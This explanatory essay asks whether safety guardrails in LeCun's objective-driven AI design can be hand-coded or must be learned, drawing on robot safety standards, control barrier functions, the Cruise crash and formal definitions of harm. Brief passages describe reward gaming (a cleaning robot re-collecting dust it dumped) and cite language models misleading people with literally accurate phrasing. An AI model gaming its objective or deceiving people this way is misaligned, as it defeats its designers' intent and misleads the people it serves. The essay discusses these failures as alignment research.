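# Can guardrail objectives for AI be written by hand, or must they be learned from human feedback?

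## What is a guardrail objective, and why is it said to make an AI safe by design?

Objective-driven AI is a proposed design for artificial intelligence in which a system acts only by searching for actions that minimise the objectives its designers have given it. It was proposed by Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at New York University and former chief AI scientist at Meta. A task objective describes the job. For a household robot fetching a glass of water, it would measure how far the glass is from the person who asked for it. A guardrail objective is meant to rule out harmful ways of doing the job, such as running into that person.

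LeCun holds that an AI would be safe by design if it checked the predicted result of a plan against its guardrails before acting. Critics reply that the check is only as good as the guardrail. An engineer can write down a limit on the speed of a robot's arm, but nobody has a comparable formula for injury or deception. A guardrail against those would have to be learned from labelled examples or human judgements, which brings back the difficulties of specifying a reward that the design is said to avoid.

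### From perception to plan

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gives the fullest account of the architecture. It is a position paper for a machine that did not yet exist and that LeCun expected would take many years to get working. Most of the machine's parts are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure changes these values little by little until the outputs fit a body of data.

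The perception module estimates the present state of the world from cameras and other sensors. This estimate is a latent state, a long list of numbers whose meanings are not fixed in advance. The world model takes a latent state and an imagined action and predicts the next latent state. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, summarize this as "state, action, next state". The cost module takes a latent state and returns a single number, which LeCun calls the energy and which represents the machine's discomfort. The actor plans by searching for actions that keep the energy low. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts all the other modules to the current task.

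An episode of planning begins when perception produces the current state, s[0]. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each of them, feeding every prediction back in to get the next. The cost module then prices each predicted state and adds up the prices:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor now changes the sequence to lower F, and repeats the process until it can't find a sequence with a lower F. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change in an action would change F and follow the gradient, the direction in which F falls fastest. Where the actions are separate choices, like moves in chess, it can search a tree of possibilities instead. The machine then carries out only the first action or the first few, looks at the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this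 model-predictive control and have used versions of it since the 1950s.

Planning in this way is slow, so LeCun adds a policy module, which maps the current state directly to an action and can learn to imitate the results of earlier planning. When the policy module chooses an action, it does not use the world model or the cost module. The guardrails then affect the machine's behaviour only through the plans that the policy module learned to imitate, and an imperfect imitation may lose some of their influence. The claim that every action passes a guardrail is therefore true when the machine is planning, but only approximately true of the machine as a whole.

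### What the cost module adds up

The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers fix and which learning cannot touch. TC is the trainable critic. Both are weighted sums of smaller costs:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each small cost gives the machine one drive, and the configurator sets the weights u and v so that the machine can focus on different subgoals at different times. The intrinsic costs LeCun suggests for a robot include ones that penalize overloads of force, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. He also suggests social drives, such as finding human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant.

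The critic estimates future intrinsic cost so that the planner doesn't have to simulate far into the future. It learns from stored states, each paired with the intrinsic cost that the machine recorded some time later, and training reduces the squared difference between that cost and the critic's estimate. Suppose a robot's hand is near a stove, the critic estimates a future cost of 1, and the heat sensor soon produces a cost of 5. The squared error is 16, and training raises the estimate for similar states. The critic learns to predict whatever the intrinsic cost measures, so it can't learn to predict a harm for which the intrinsic cost has no term.

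This makes the intrinsic cost the foundation of the arrangement. LeCun insists that it "must be immutable and not subject to learning", and he also rules out external modification, because the machine's behaviour might otherwise collapse or drift towards something bad. Presumably the concern is that a learner that could revise its own measure of discomfort might reduce its discomfort by revising the measure, without changing anything in the world.

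The paper mentions guardrails only briefly, in its discussion of the configurator. LeCun proposes that the configurator should only adjust the weights of the intrinsic cost, because a more complex modulation might make the machine's drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". The guardrails are therefore part of the intrinsic cost, and their formulas stay fixed, but the configurator can change how much influence they have. It could switch a guardrail off by setting its weight to zero, since the equations contain no lower limit on the weights. Designers could prevent this by stopping the configurator from changing the guardrail weights, but they would have to add that restriction to the equations. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

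### Penalty or constraint

A weighted sum has another consequence. For example, a warehouse robot can carry a box by a long route around a worker or a short route that passes too close to him. The guardrail gives a penalty of 10 for passing too close.

| | Task cost | Guardrail penalty | Sum | Under a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, around the worker | 20 | 0 | 20 | allowed |
| Plan B, close past the worker | 8 | 10 | 18 | excluded |

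Plan B lowers the task cost by 12 and incurs a penalty of 10, so its total is 2 lower than plan A's and the planner chooses it. The guardrail has not malfunctioned. It detected the danger and added the penalty, but the penalty was smaller than the reduction in task cost. Doubling the guardrail's weight raises plan B's total to 28, so the planner chooses plan A instead, but it will choose plan B again if a longer detour raises plan A's cost to 40.

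To be certain that every violation raises the total cost, the designers would have to know the largest saving in task cost and the smallest penalty that a violation could bring. The weight must exceed that saving divided by that penalty. For example, if savings never exceed 100 and penalties never fall below 10, the weight must be above 10. If the possible savings have no upper bound, no finite weight is enough.

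With a hard constraint, the planner instead minimises the task cost alone, but only among plans whose predicted states all keep the guardrail cost at or below a set limit. This rules out Plan B, however low its task cost. Sometimes no plan qualifies, so the machine needs a fallback, such as stopping, which is harmless for a warehouse robot but may not be for a car on a motorway.

Uncertainty complicates both versions. In LeCun's design, the world model can predict several possible futures, and the planner can use either the average or the worst of them. A plan with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a penalty of 100 has a worst-case penalty of 100 but an expected penalty of only 1, which a modest gain in speed can outweigh. A constraint on the worst case would exclude that plan, and might exclude most useful plans too, since few actions near people are free of all risk. Someone therefore has to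 decide how much predicted risk is tolerable.

The 2022 equations describe penalties, but in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) describes both penalties and constraints. The machine finds an action sequence that "minimizes the objectives", which are again summed, while a slide on dialogue systems includes guardrail modules that "implement constraints". LeCun also writes that minimising costs "gives guarantees". However, minimisation guarantees only the lowest total, which can include a violated guardrail, as the warehouse example shows.

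By August 2025, LeCun was describing systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails", in a post that Crest Africa quoted. Mathematicians use "subject to" to introduce a constraint, which suggests the stricter reading, that the system cannot violate its guardrails. His safety claim requires either that reading or guardrail weights large enough to have the same effect. But the post gave no equation, so it is more evidence of his intent than a specification.

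### The claim of safety by design

LeCun's case for guardrails grew out of a criticism of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the 2023 slides, he assumes that each token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect, so an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being correct. If e is 1 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent after 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 500. He concludes that such models "are not controllable" and cannot be fixed without a major redesign. However, the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A system that corrects its mistakes does not fit the second assumption, so the calculation does not support so strong a conclusion.

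LeCun also objects to how developers make these models behave, and this objection does not depend on the formula. Developers fine-tune the models, which means training a finished model further on examples of good answers or on people's ratings. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun argues that fine-tuning can never cover everything because the supply of possible questions is infinite. Developers train for the common questions, and the model may produce nonsense on the many rare ones. An objective that the machine uses while it plans would apply to rare questions as much as to common ones.

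The 2023 slides define guardrail objectives as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". In the basic diagram, the task cost applies to the final state, whereas the guardrail costs apply to every predicted state. A plan that passes through dangerous states is therefore penalized even if it ends well, and the machine can choose it only if the weights on the costs allow it. If the machine plans at several levels, each level has its own guardrails. LeCun's example is a journey from his office in New York to Paris, where a higher level plans to reach the airport and a lower one plans to get down to the street and find a taxi.

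He applies the same scheme to conversation. The machine would first plan an answer as an abstract representation, adjust it until the costs were low, and then turn it into words. Guardrail costs would cover factuality, toxicity and style, and he says there would be "no need for RLHF fine-tuning", which is the standard method of training a chatbot on human ratings. He doesn't specify on the slide what would compute a cost for toxicity, though he lists "Learning Cost Modules" among the problems still to solve. The approach he names is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from the behaviour of people who seem to be pursuing it.

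LeCun (2024) states the claim more strongly in *Objective-Driven AI*, a later version of the talk given at Harvard. He says the machine should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and that guardrail objectives can make systems "safe by construction", whereas in 2023 he said only that they could make systems safe. He still lists learning cost modules as an unsolved problem. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun has compared the risk from AI to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep low, and he expects designers to improve guardrails similarly, by trial and error.

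LeCun's August 2025 post responded to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and had urged researchers to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he named subservience to humans and empathy as guardrails, and added many simple low-level rules, such as not running people over. He described them as hard-coded goals that would do for machines what instincts and drives do for animals. The post gives the clearest picture of what he wants the guardrails to contain, but some are much harder to measure than others, since a sensor can measure the distance between a wheel and a foot but not empathy.

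LeCun is now pursuing the design at Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, a Paris company where he is executive chairman. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer, and plans applications in industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" as one of four properties it wants its systems to have, and says that they will plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails". It does not explain in its statement of aims how anyone would build a guardrail or whether any would be trained. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun discusses world models and planning at length, but not guardrails. The best indications are still the older ones, which seem to conflict. LeCun makes the intrinsic cost untrainable, yet he also writes in the 2022 paper that his scheme differs from classical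 control in that "the world model and the cost function are learned". The critic, which is learned, would explain that remark if the intrinsic cost can work without any learned part.

### What it would mean to train a guardrail

The simplest learned part a guardrail could use is a classifier, a model that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples people have labelled. After training on many scenes labelled "someone is hurt" or "nobody is hurt", it can give a probability of injury for a new scene. A guardrail could use that probability as its cost. When a yes or no is too coarse, developers train a model to give a score. A reward model scores how good an output or outcome is according to the people who supplied the judgements, and a cost model scores how harmful it is.

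People are often better at comparing two things than at putting a number on one. In preference learning they see a pair of options and choose, and training fits scores that would make their choices likely. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers option A to option B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the model's score and e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives A about 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the RLHF of LeCun's slides, puts such judgements to work. A language model produces many answers, people rate or compare them, and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. Usually a reward model learns from the human ratings first and then stands in for the raters, who could never read all the answers that training requires.

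The weak point is the gap between the objective a system has and the one its designers had in mind, which is called reward misspecification. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dust it collects could raise its score by emptying its bag on the carpet and collecting the dust again. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general claim that a measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people or machines try to optimise it. In machine learning, the corresponding failure is over-optimisation, in which a system pushes a learned score so high that the quality it was meant to measure begins to fall. A planner that works entirely by searching for the lowest cost is likely to be vulnerable to this failure.

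Learned scores also suffer from distribution shift, the use of a model on inputs unlike those it trained on. LeCun makes this complaint about fine-tuned chatbots, and it would also apply to a guardrail trained on labelled examples. Freezing the guardrail after training would not help. A frozen classifier is immutable, as the 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be, but it is still learned, and it keeps any errors it picked up in training. A hand-written guardrail avoids this problem because nothing in its formula is fitted to data.

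Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged the 2022 paper on this question in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Byrnes places the unsolved problem in the intrinsic cost module, which everything else depends on. He also describes the paper as an early-stage vision that treats every other part of the machine just as briefly, which is a fair reason not to assume that LeCun was avoiding the question.

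If nobody can write a formula that recognises injury or deception in a predicted state, engineers must train a model to recognise it, using somebody's judgement of harm as the training target. That judgement may be mistaken or incomplete, so a further standard has to specify or check it, and that standard raises the same problem whether people write it by hand or train a model to learn it.

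## Which guardrails can be written by hand, and what do they still depend on?

Engineers already write guardrails by hand for machines that work near people. The best-developed are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. In 2016, a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, set the first detailed limits for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed that specification and turned its recommended methods into requirements (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

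### Limits on force, speed and distance

One of these methods, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch a person but limits how hard. The 2025 edition gives maximum forces and pressures for 29 regions of the body, with separate values for a trapped body part, which cannot move away, and for one that can recoil from a blow. Whoever installs the robot must measure the contact forces.

An engineer can convert a force limit into a speed limit, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. The conversion treats the body part as a spring. Compressing a spring of stiffness k until it pushes back with force F takes an energy of F²/2k, and the collision must not deliver more than that. This gives

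v ≤ F / √(mk)

where m combines the effective masses of the arm and the body part (their product divided by their sum). For example, with a limit of 100 newtons, a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and 2 kilograms on each side, m is 1 kilogram and the arm may move at up to 1 metre per second.

The other main method, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot far enough away to stop before anyone touches it. The distance between them must never fall below

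S = H + R + B + C + Z

H is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops. R is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and B is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives typical values for a small robot arm. The person moves at 0.8 metres per second and the arm at 0.3, the arm reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15, C is 0.08 metres and Z totals 0.04. If the arm slows at a constant rate, S is about 0.35 metres. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, S rises to about 0.53 metres.

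*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer zone. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the outer zone, and stops when the person enters the inner one. If the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1.5 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is at 1 metre.

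Even a simple rule can depend on a number that is hard to determine. The safety standard ISO 13855 sets the distance between a machine and its light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when anything interrupts them. The distance is the person's speed multiplied by the machine's stopping time, plus an allowance for reaching through. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies this formula to a walking robot, whose stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride. Engineers can use the longest stopping time they measure, but they can't derive or certify that value.

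Cars have a comparable rule. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, sets the minimum gap behind the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

In this formula, v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at c. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 40 metres. If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap falls to about 13 metres, so even with an exact formula, someone has to decide what braking to assume.

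These rules can be written by hand because they use only distances, speeds, forces, masses and times, which instruments can measure or engineers can bound by testing. None of them includes a variable for injury. Instead, people decided in advance how much force or how small a gap was acceptable, and the formula compares a measurement with that limit.

### Control barrier functions

A minimum distance is useless if the arm reaches it too fast to stop. A control barrier function prevents this by restricting every command along the way. The engineer writes a function h that is zero or positive when the situation is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot arm, h might be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.25 metres. In every safe state there must be a command that satisfies

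dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

and the controller may use only such commands. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with it, and the simplest choice is a constant γ times h. If γ is 2 per second, the gap may shrink at up to 2 metres per second when h is 1 metre, at 0.2 metres per second when h is 0.1 metres, and not at all when h is zero. At worst, h decays exponentially towards zero without crossing it. A system that starts in a safe state therefore remains in one, a property that control engineers call forward invariance.

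This is a mathematical proof, and nothing comparable exists for a chatbot trained on human ratings. But it holds only if the equations of motion are accurate, the controller's estimate of the state is correct, and the motors are strong enough to carry out a command that satisfies the inequality. If a person runs at the robot, the motors may be too weak to do so.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested the method on an industrial arm. They define h as the smallest distance to a person that would occur during an emergency stop, minus a margin of 0.25 metres. The controller recalculates h 500 times a second from the person's position, speed and acceleration, and brakes as hard as it can if no command satisfies the constraints. In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, a conventional controller halted so often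 that it completed only 41 laps of a pick-and-place route. The version of the new controller they preferred completed 789 laps and reached 93 per cent of its waypoints. Another version completed 994 laps but reached only 63 per cent of its waypoints. It avoided people by swerving, sometimes into their workspace, because the constraint limited how close the arm came to a person but not where else it went.

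In a test with a live person, h sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had moved faster than the controller's estimate allowed for and the arm could not reverse instantly. Parma and colleagues call this potentially hazardous and suggest a larger margin. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is true only when the method's assumptions hold, and in this test they sometimes did not.

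The controller located the person with a camera and software that finds 18 points on the human body, and a separate radar-camera sensor checked the person's position. Body-tracking software is normally a trained neural network, so although the inequality was written by hand, one of its main inputs probably came from a learned model. Some engineers also train h itself, which makes the whole guardrail learned.

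### The kitchen-knife rule

LeCun's own example, in the 2025 post quoted by The Decoder, is that a household robot should not swing its arm around when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife. The factory standard, ISO 10218-2, would not cover this robot because it excludes service robots, household products and hazards from processing food (ISO, 2025). The standard's usual ways of softening a contact, such as rounded edges and padded surfaces, would also do little to make a knife safer.

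A programmer could write LeCun's rule as a check on every state in a plan:

```
for each predicted state:
    swing = hand_speed > 0.25 m/s          # measured
    knife = is_knife(object_in_hand)       # learned
    limit = 2.0 m if knife else 1.0 m      # chosen by a person
    for each object in the scene:
        person = is_person(object)         # learned
        near   = distance(hand, object) < limit   # measured
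        if swing and person and near:
            reject the plan
```

The robot can calculate the speed of its hand from sensors in its joints, and ISO 10218 sets the limit for reduced speed at 0.25 metres per second. This limit is a rough substitute for "swing", since it forbids a brisk wave and permits a slow cut. A depth camera can measure the distance to any surface, but the rule concerns the distance to a person, so the robot must first pick the person out. Nobody has written a formula that reliably finds people in camera images, whatever their clothing, posture or lighting, so engineers train a detector on labelled pictures, and they would do the same for knives.

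The labels in the code describe the present moment, but in a plan all the values are predictions. The robot can use its commands and the laws of mechanics to work out where its own arm will be, but it needs a world model to predict where the person will be.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 arm movements a day, each fast enough to count as a swing unless the guardrail intervenes, and a person is within reach during 5 per cent of them. The guardrail should intervene 50 times a day. If the detector misses the person 1 per cent of the time, the robot swings its arm with someone within reach once every two days on average, even though the rule is perfect. Most of these swings would hit nobody, because the person would also have to be in the arm's path. But 10,000 such robots would make 5,000 of these swings a day. To reduce the rate to one per robot every ten years, the detector could miss a person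 no more than about once in 180,000 times.

If the detector misses someone half hidden behind a counter in one camera frame, it will probably miss them in the next, so checking twice helps less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, two checks would miss one person in 10,000, and an unguarded swing would happen about every 200 days. Designers can also make the detector more sensitive, but the robot will then stop more often for coats hanging on chairs.

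A guardrail can avoid learned recognition altogether by assuming the worst about every object. A light curtain stops a machine no matter what crosses its beams, and a household robot could likewise treat every nearby object as a person and everything in its hand as a knife. Every condition in the guardrail could then be measured directly, so the guardrail would be entirely hand-written. This would cause few unnecessary stops in a fenced factory cell, where hardly anything enters except workers. In a kitchen, where a chair or a cupboard door is nearly always within reach, the robot could hardly ever move faster than a crawl. Designers can therefore have this guardrail without any learning if they accept a slow robot, but they need learned recognition to make the robot useful as well.

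### A safety response to a wrong inference

A designed safety response can cause harm when its input is wrong. This happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in an accident involving a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent with California's utilities regulator.

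A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had just begun to brake when it struck her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that the car may not have been able to avoid this collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved forward again, dragging the woman about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

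Cruise had designed the car to respond to a collision according to its severity, which depended partly on where the impact occurred. A frontal impact with the pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop, while after a side impact the car was meant to pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic. Just before the collision, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, detected only the woman's raised leg. The tracking data did not reflect her true position, so the software registered a side impact and made the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, and the software did not classify the location as suitable for stopping.

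The car had also classified the woman only intermittently, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the dragging. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles as pedestrians, much as the cautious kitchen robot would, so it did not need to recognise her as a person. It still had to locate her. The car eventually stopped because of a much simpler measurement. Its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which triggered a fault state and an immediate stop, and the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

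The public version of Exponent's analysis blacks out most of the details of the perception system, so readers can't tell from it whether a trained model or conventional tracking code got the woman's position wrong. The map error was a separate mistake. The accident is therefore stronger evidence about rules with false inputs than about learned models in particular. Cruise says it updated the software and filed a voluntary recall that November. LeCun expects this kind of improvement by trial and error, but here the error seriously injured someone.

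### Fixed formulas over a latent state

The rules for the kitchen robot and the Cruise car use named quantities, such as a distance or the side of an impact. LeCun's cost module receives a latent state, whose numbers have no names. A programmer could require the 212th number to stay above 0.5, but this would not be a safety rule unless someone knew what the number represented. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the risks of world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that the physical content of a latent state may not be directly visible, and that the model may compress information about a hazard or fail to distinguish the hazard from something else.

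Engineers can read a latent state with a probe, a small model trained to recover one named quantity. They would record many situations in which they knew the true distance between the robot's hand and the nearest person. They would then fit the weights w and the constant b so that

d = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ + b

came close to that distance, where s₁ to sₙ are the numbers in the latent state. The guardrail could then require d to be at least 1 metre. A person would have chosen the 1 metre, but the weights would come from data, so the guardrail as a whole would be partly learned.

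Retraining the world model can break the probe, because training for accurate prediction does not by itself keep information in the same place. Suppose a very small world model represents a scene with two numbers: the distance to a person in metres and the speed of the arm in metres per second. The guardrail reads the first number and requires it to be at least 0.5. When a person is 0.3 metres away and the arm is moving at 1.2 metres per second, the state is (0.3, 1.2), and the guardrail rejects it. Engineers then retrain the model, and it happens to store the two numbers in the opposite order. Its predictions are just as accurate, but the same scene is now (1.2, 0.3), and the guardrail accepts it because it reads 1.2 as the distance. In a real model the change would be less tidy, with each quantity spread across many numbers.

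This is a problem for LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost be immutable. His machine is meant to keep learning about the world, so the models that supply the cost module's input would change, and its formula could come to measure something else without anyone editing it. Designers could freeze the perception module and the format of the latent state, but that would limit what the machine can learn. They could also refit and test the probe after every update, but then part of the guardrail would have to be relearned each time.

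A probe also can't recover information that the latent state doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in ways that matter for safety. For example, a model trained only to predict whether a glass reaches the table may keep no record of a child standing behind the table. LeCun's world models learn to predict the world more generally, so they should retain more. But they are designed to leave out details that are hard to predict, and designers would have to check that none of those details matter for safety.

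Some world models represent objects and their positions explicitly, which makes a distance rule much easier to apply. Wang and colleagues note that these models depend on detecting and tracking the objects correctly, and can miss rare or hidden ones. Engineers could also place a barrier function beneath the planner that reads the joint sensors and a laser scanner directly and overrides unsafe commands. Retraining the world model would not affect the barrier function, but the function could look only a moment ahead, so it could not reject a plan that would cause harm several minutes later.

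Engineers can write a guardrail's rule by hand, but the system usually still has to learn to recognize what the rule refers to. They can check learned distance estimates against laser measurements and count the errors. No instrument detects people or knives as such, but human labellers rarely disagree about whether an object is a person or a knife. Labels for injury or deception would be much harder to check.

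## Can injury and deception be defined precisely enough to program?

People often disagree about whether an action harmed or deceived someone. Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether a drug or a disease killed a patient. Others are about what counts as harm or deception, which no measurement could settle.

### Cases that the words of a rule do not settle

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty with a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) discusses bicycles, roller skates and baby strollers, which seem to fit the definition of a vehicle but would be unreasonable to keep out. *Closing the Loop* (2026) mentions toy cars and a tank that serves as a war memorial. Hart wrote that a rule has a "core of settled meaning", where its application is clear, and a "penumbra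 of doubt", where it is not. He called this feature of language open texture.

A programmer could remove the doubt by defining a vehicle as anything with a motor that weighs more than 50 kilograms. A computer could apply this definition to any object of known weight, but it would turn away an ambulance and admit a horse and cart. Writing a precise definition is therefore much easier than finding one that also gives acceptable answers in cases its author never considered.

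Courts deal with such cases as they arise. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Hart held that judges need some discretion because nobody can specify in advance what to do in every future circumstance. Their decisions become precedents, which help to settle similar disputes later. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators deliberately use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" so that courts can decide case by case. A planner cannot wait for a court, because its guardrail has to return a cost for every predicted state, including the unclear ones.

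Harm has many borderline cases. A surgeon cuts a patient open to cure him. A vaccine gives many people a sore arm and a very few a serious reaction, while protecting most of them from a disease. A boxer accepts the risk of a broken nose. Someone who walks past a drowning child does nothing to the child. A guardrail that penalised bodily damage would forbid the surgery but allow walking past the child.

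Doubtful cases of deception include bluffing at poker, where all the players have agreed to a game that allows it, and the lies friends tell to keep a birthday party secret. A true statement can also mislead, as when a seller says that nobody has ever complained about a car's brakes, but nobody has driven the car since he fitted them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites research in which language models used literally accurate phrasing to shift how people would interpret legislation.

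### Harm as a comparison

The most exact definitions of harm compare how well off a person is with how well off he would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. For a finite list of outcomes, it is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action, x the circumstances and y the outcome. The default action used for comparison is ā, and y* is an outcome it might have produced instead. The utility U scores how good an outcome is for the person affected. The formula sums over every possible y*, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened. Because of the max, only outcomes y* that would have left the person better off add to the harm. To judge an action in advance, a machine would average h over the action's possible outcomes.

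Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of the people who have it if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

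| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 800 | 800 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 200 | 100 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0 | 0.1 |

The two treatments have the same survival rate, but treatment 2 kills 100 people who would have lived without it. To make a machine avoid such harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where h is the harm and λ is a number the designers choose. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

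LeCun's cost module has no way to make this comparison, because it scores each predicted state separately. A state in which the patient is dead gets the same score whether the disease or the treatment killed him, unless the latent state happens to record the difference. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on what happens, and they include reward models trained on human feedback. Under mild assumptions, they prove that for every factual objective there is some change in the environment after which a policy with the best possible score is needlessly harmful. A policy is needlessly harmful if another would do the person at least as much good with less harm. Retraining the machine in the new environment does not help. The proof does not show how often such changes would occur in practice.

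LeCun's machine could make the comparison by running its world model twice from the same state, once with the planned action and once with the default. It would have to keep hidden facts about the patient, such as an allergy, the same in both runs. This would add to the 2022 equations but would not require a new module.

The formula can also change real decisions. Richens and colleagues applied it to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose that gave the greatest average improvement in symptoms, a somewhat lower one reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the improvement by only 2 per cent.

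### Who chooses the default?

The default action determines whether an omission counts as harm. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, most people would say she has failed to benefit him but has not harmed him. The formula gives the same result if the default is that she keeps the clubs, because her action matches it. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, which they regard as part of the question the analyst is asking.

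Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default utility d instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the outcome's utility for them is below d and if taking that action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse. Their example of an omission is a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, d is the waiter's utility with a tip, so the customer harms him. In much of Europe, d is his utility without one, so the customer does not. They offer no general recipe for choosing d and regard this flexibility as an advantage, because reasonable people can disagree about harm. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life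 may be disagreeing about d.

Whether a harm counts as strict also depends on which actions are listed as possible. Beckers and colleagues describe a driverless car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, while its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a fence and injures him. This outcome has a utility of 0.5, compared with 0 for the collision and 1 for escaping without injury, and the default utility is also 1. If the car could only hit the fence or carry on, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because carrying on would have been worse. Bob says he would have avoided the crash if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the analyst adds an alert to the list of actions, the harm was strict. The same problem would arise with a planner, since its designers decide which alternatives it considers.

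Each group has found counterexamples to the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula from Richens and colleagues assigns zero harm to the prescription. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that the natural baseline here is no treatment.

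Beckers and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which an officer could try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But their test of causation allows the analyst to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, and on that test the officer harmed the soldier.

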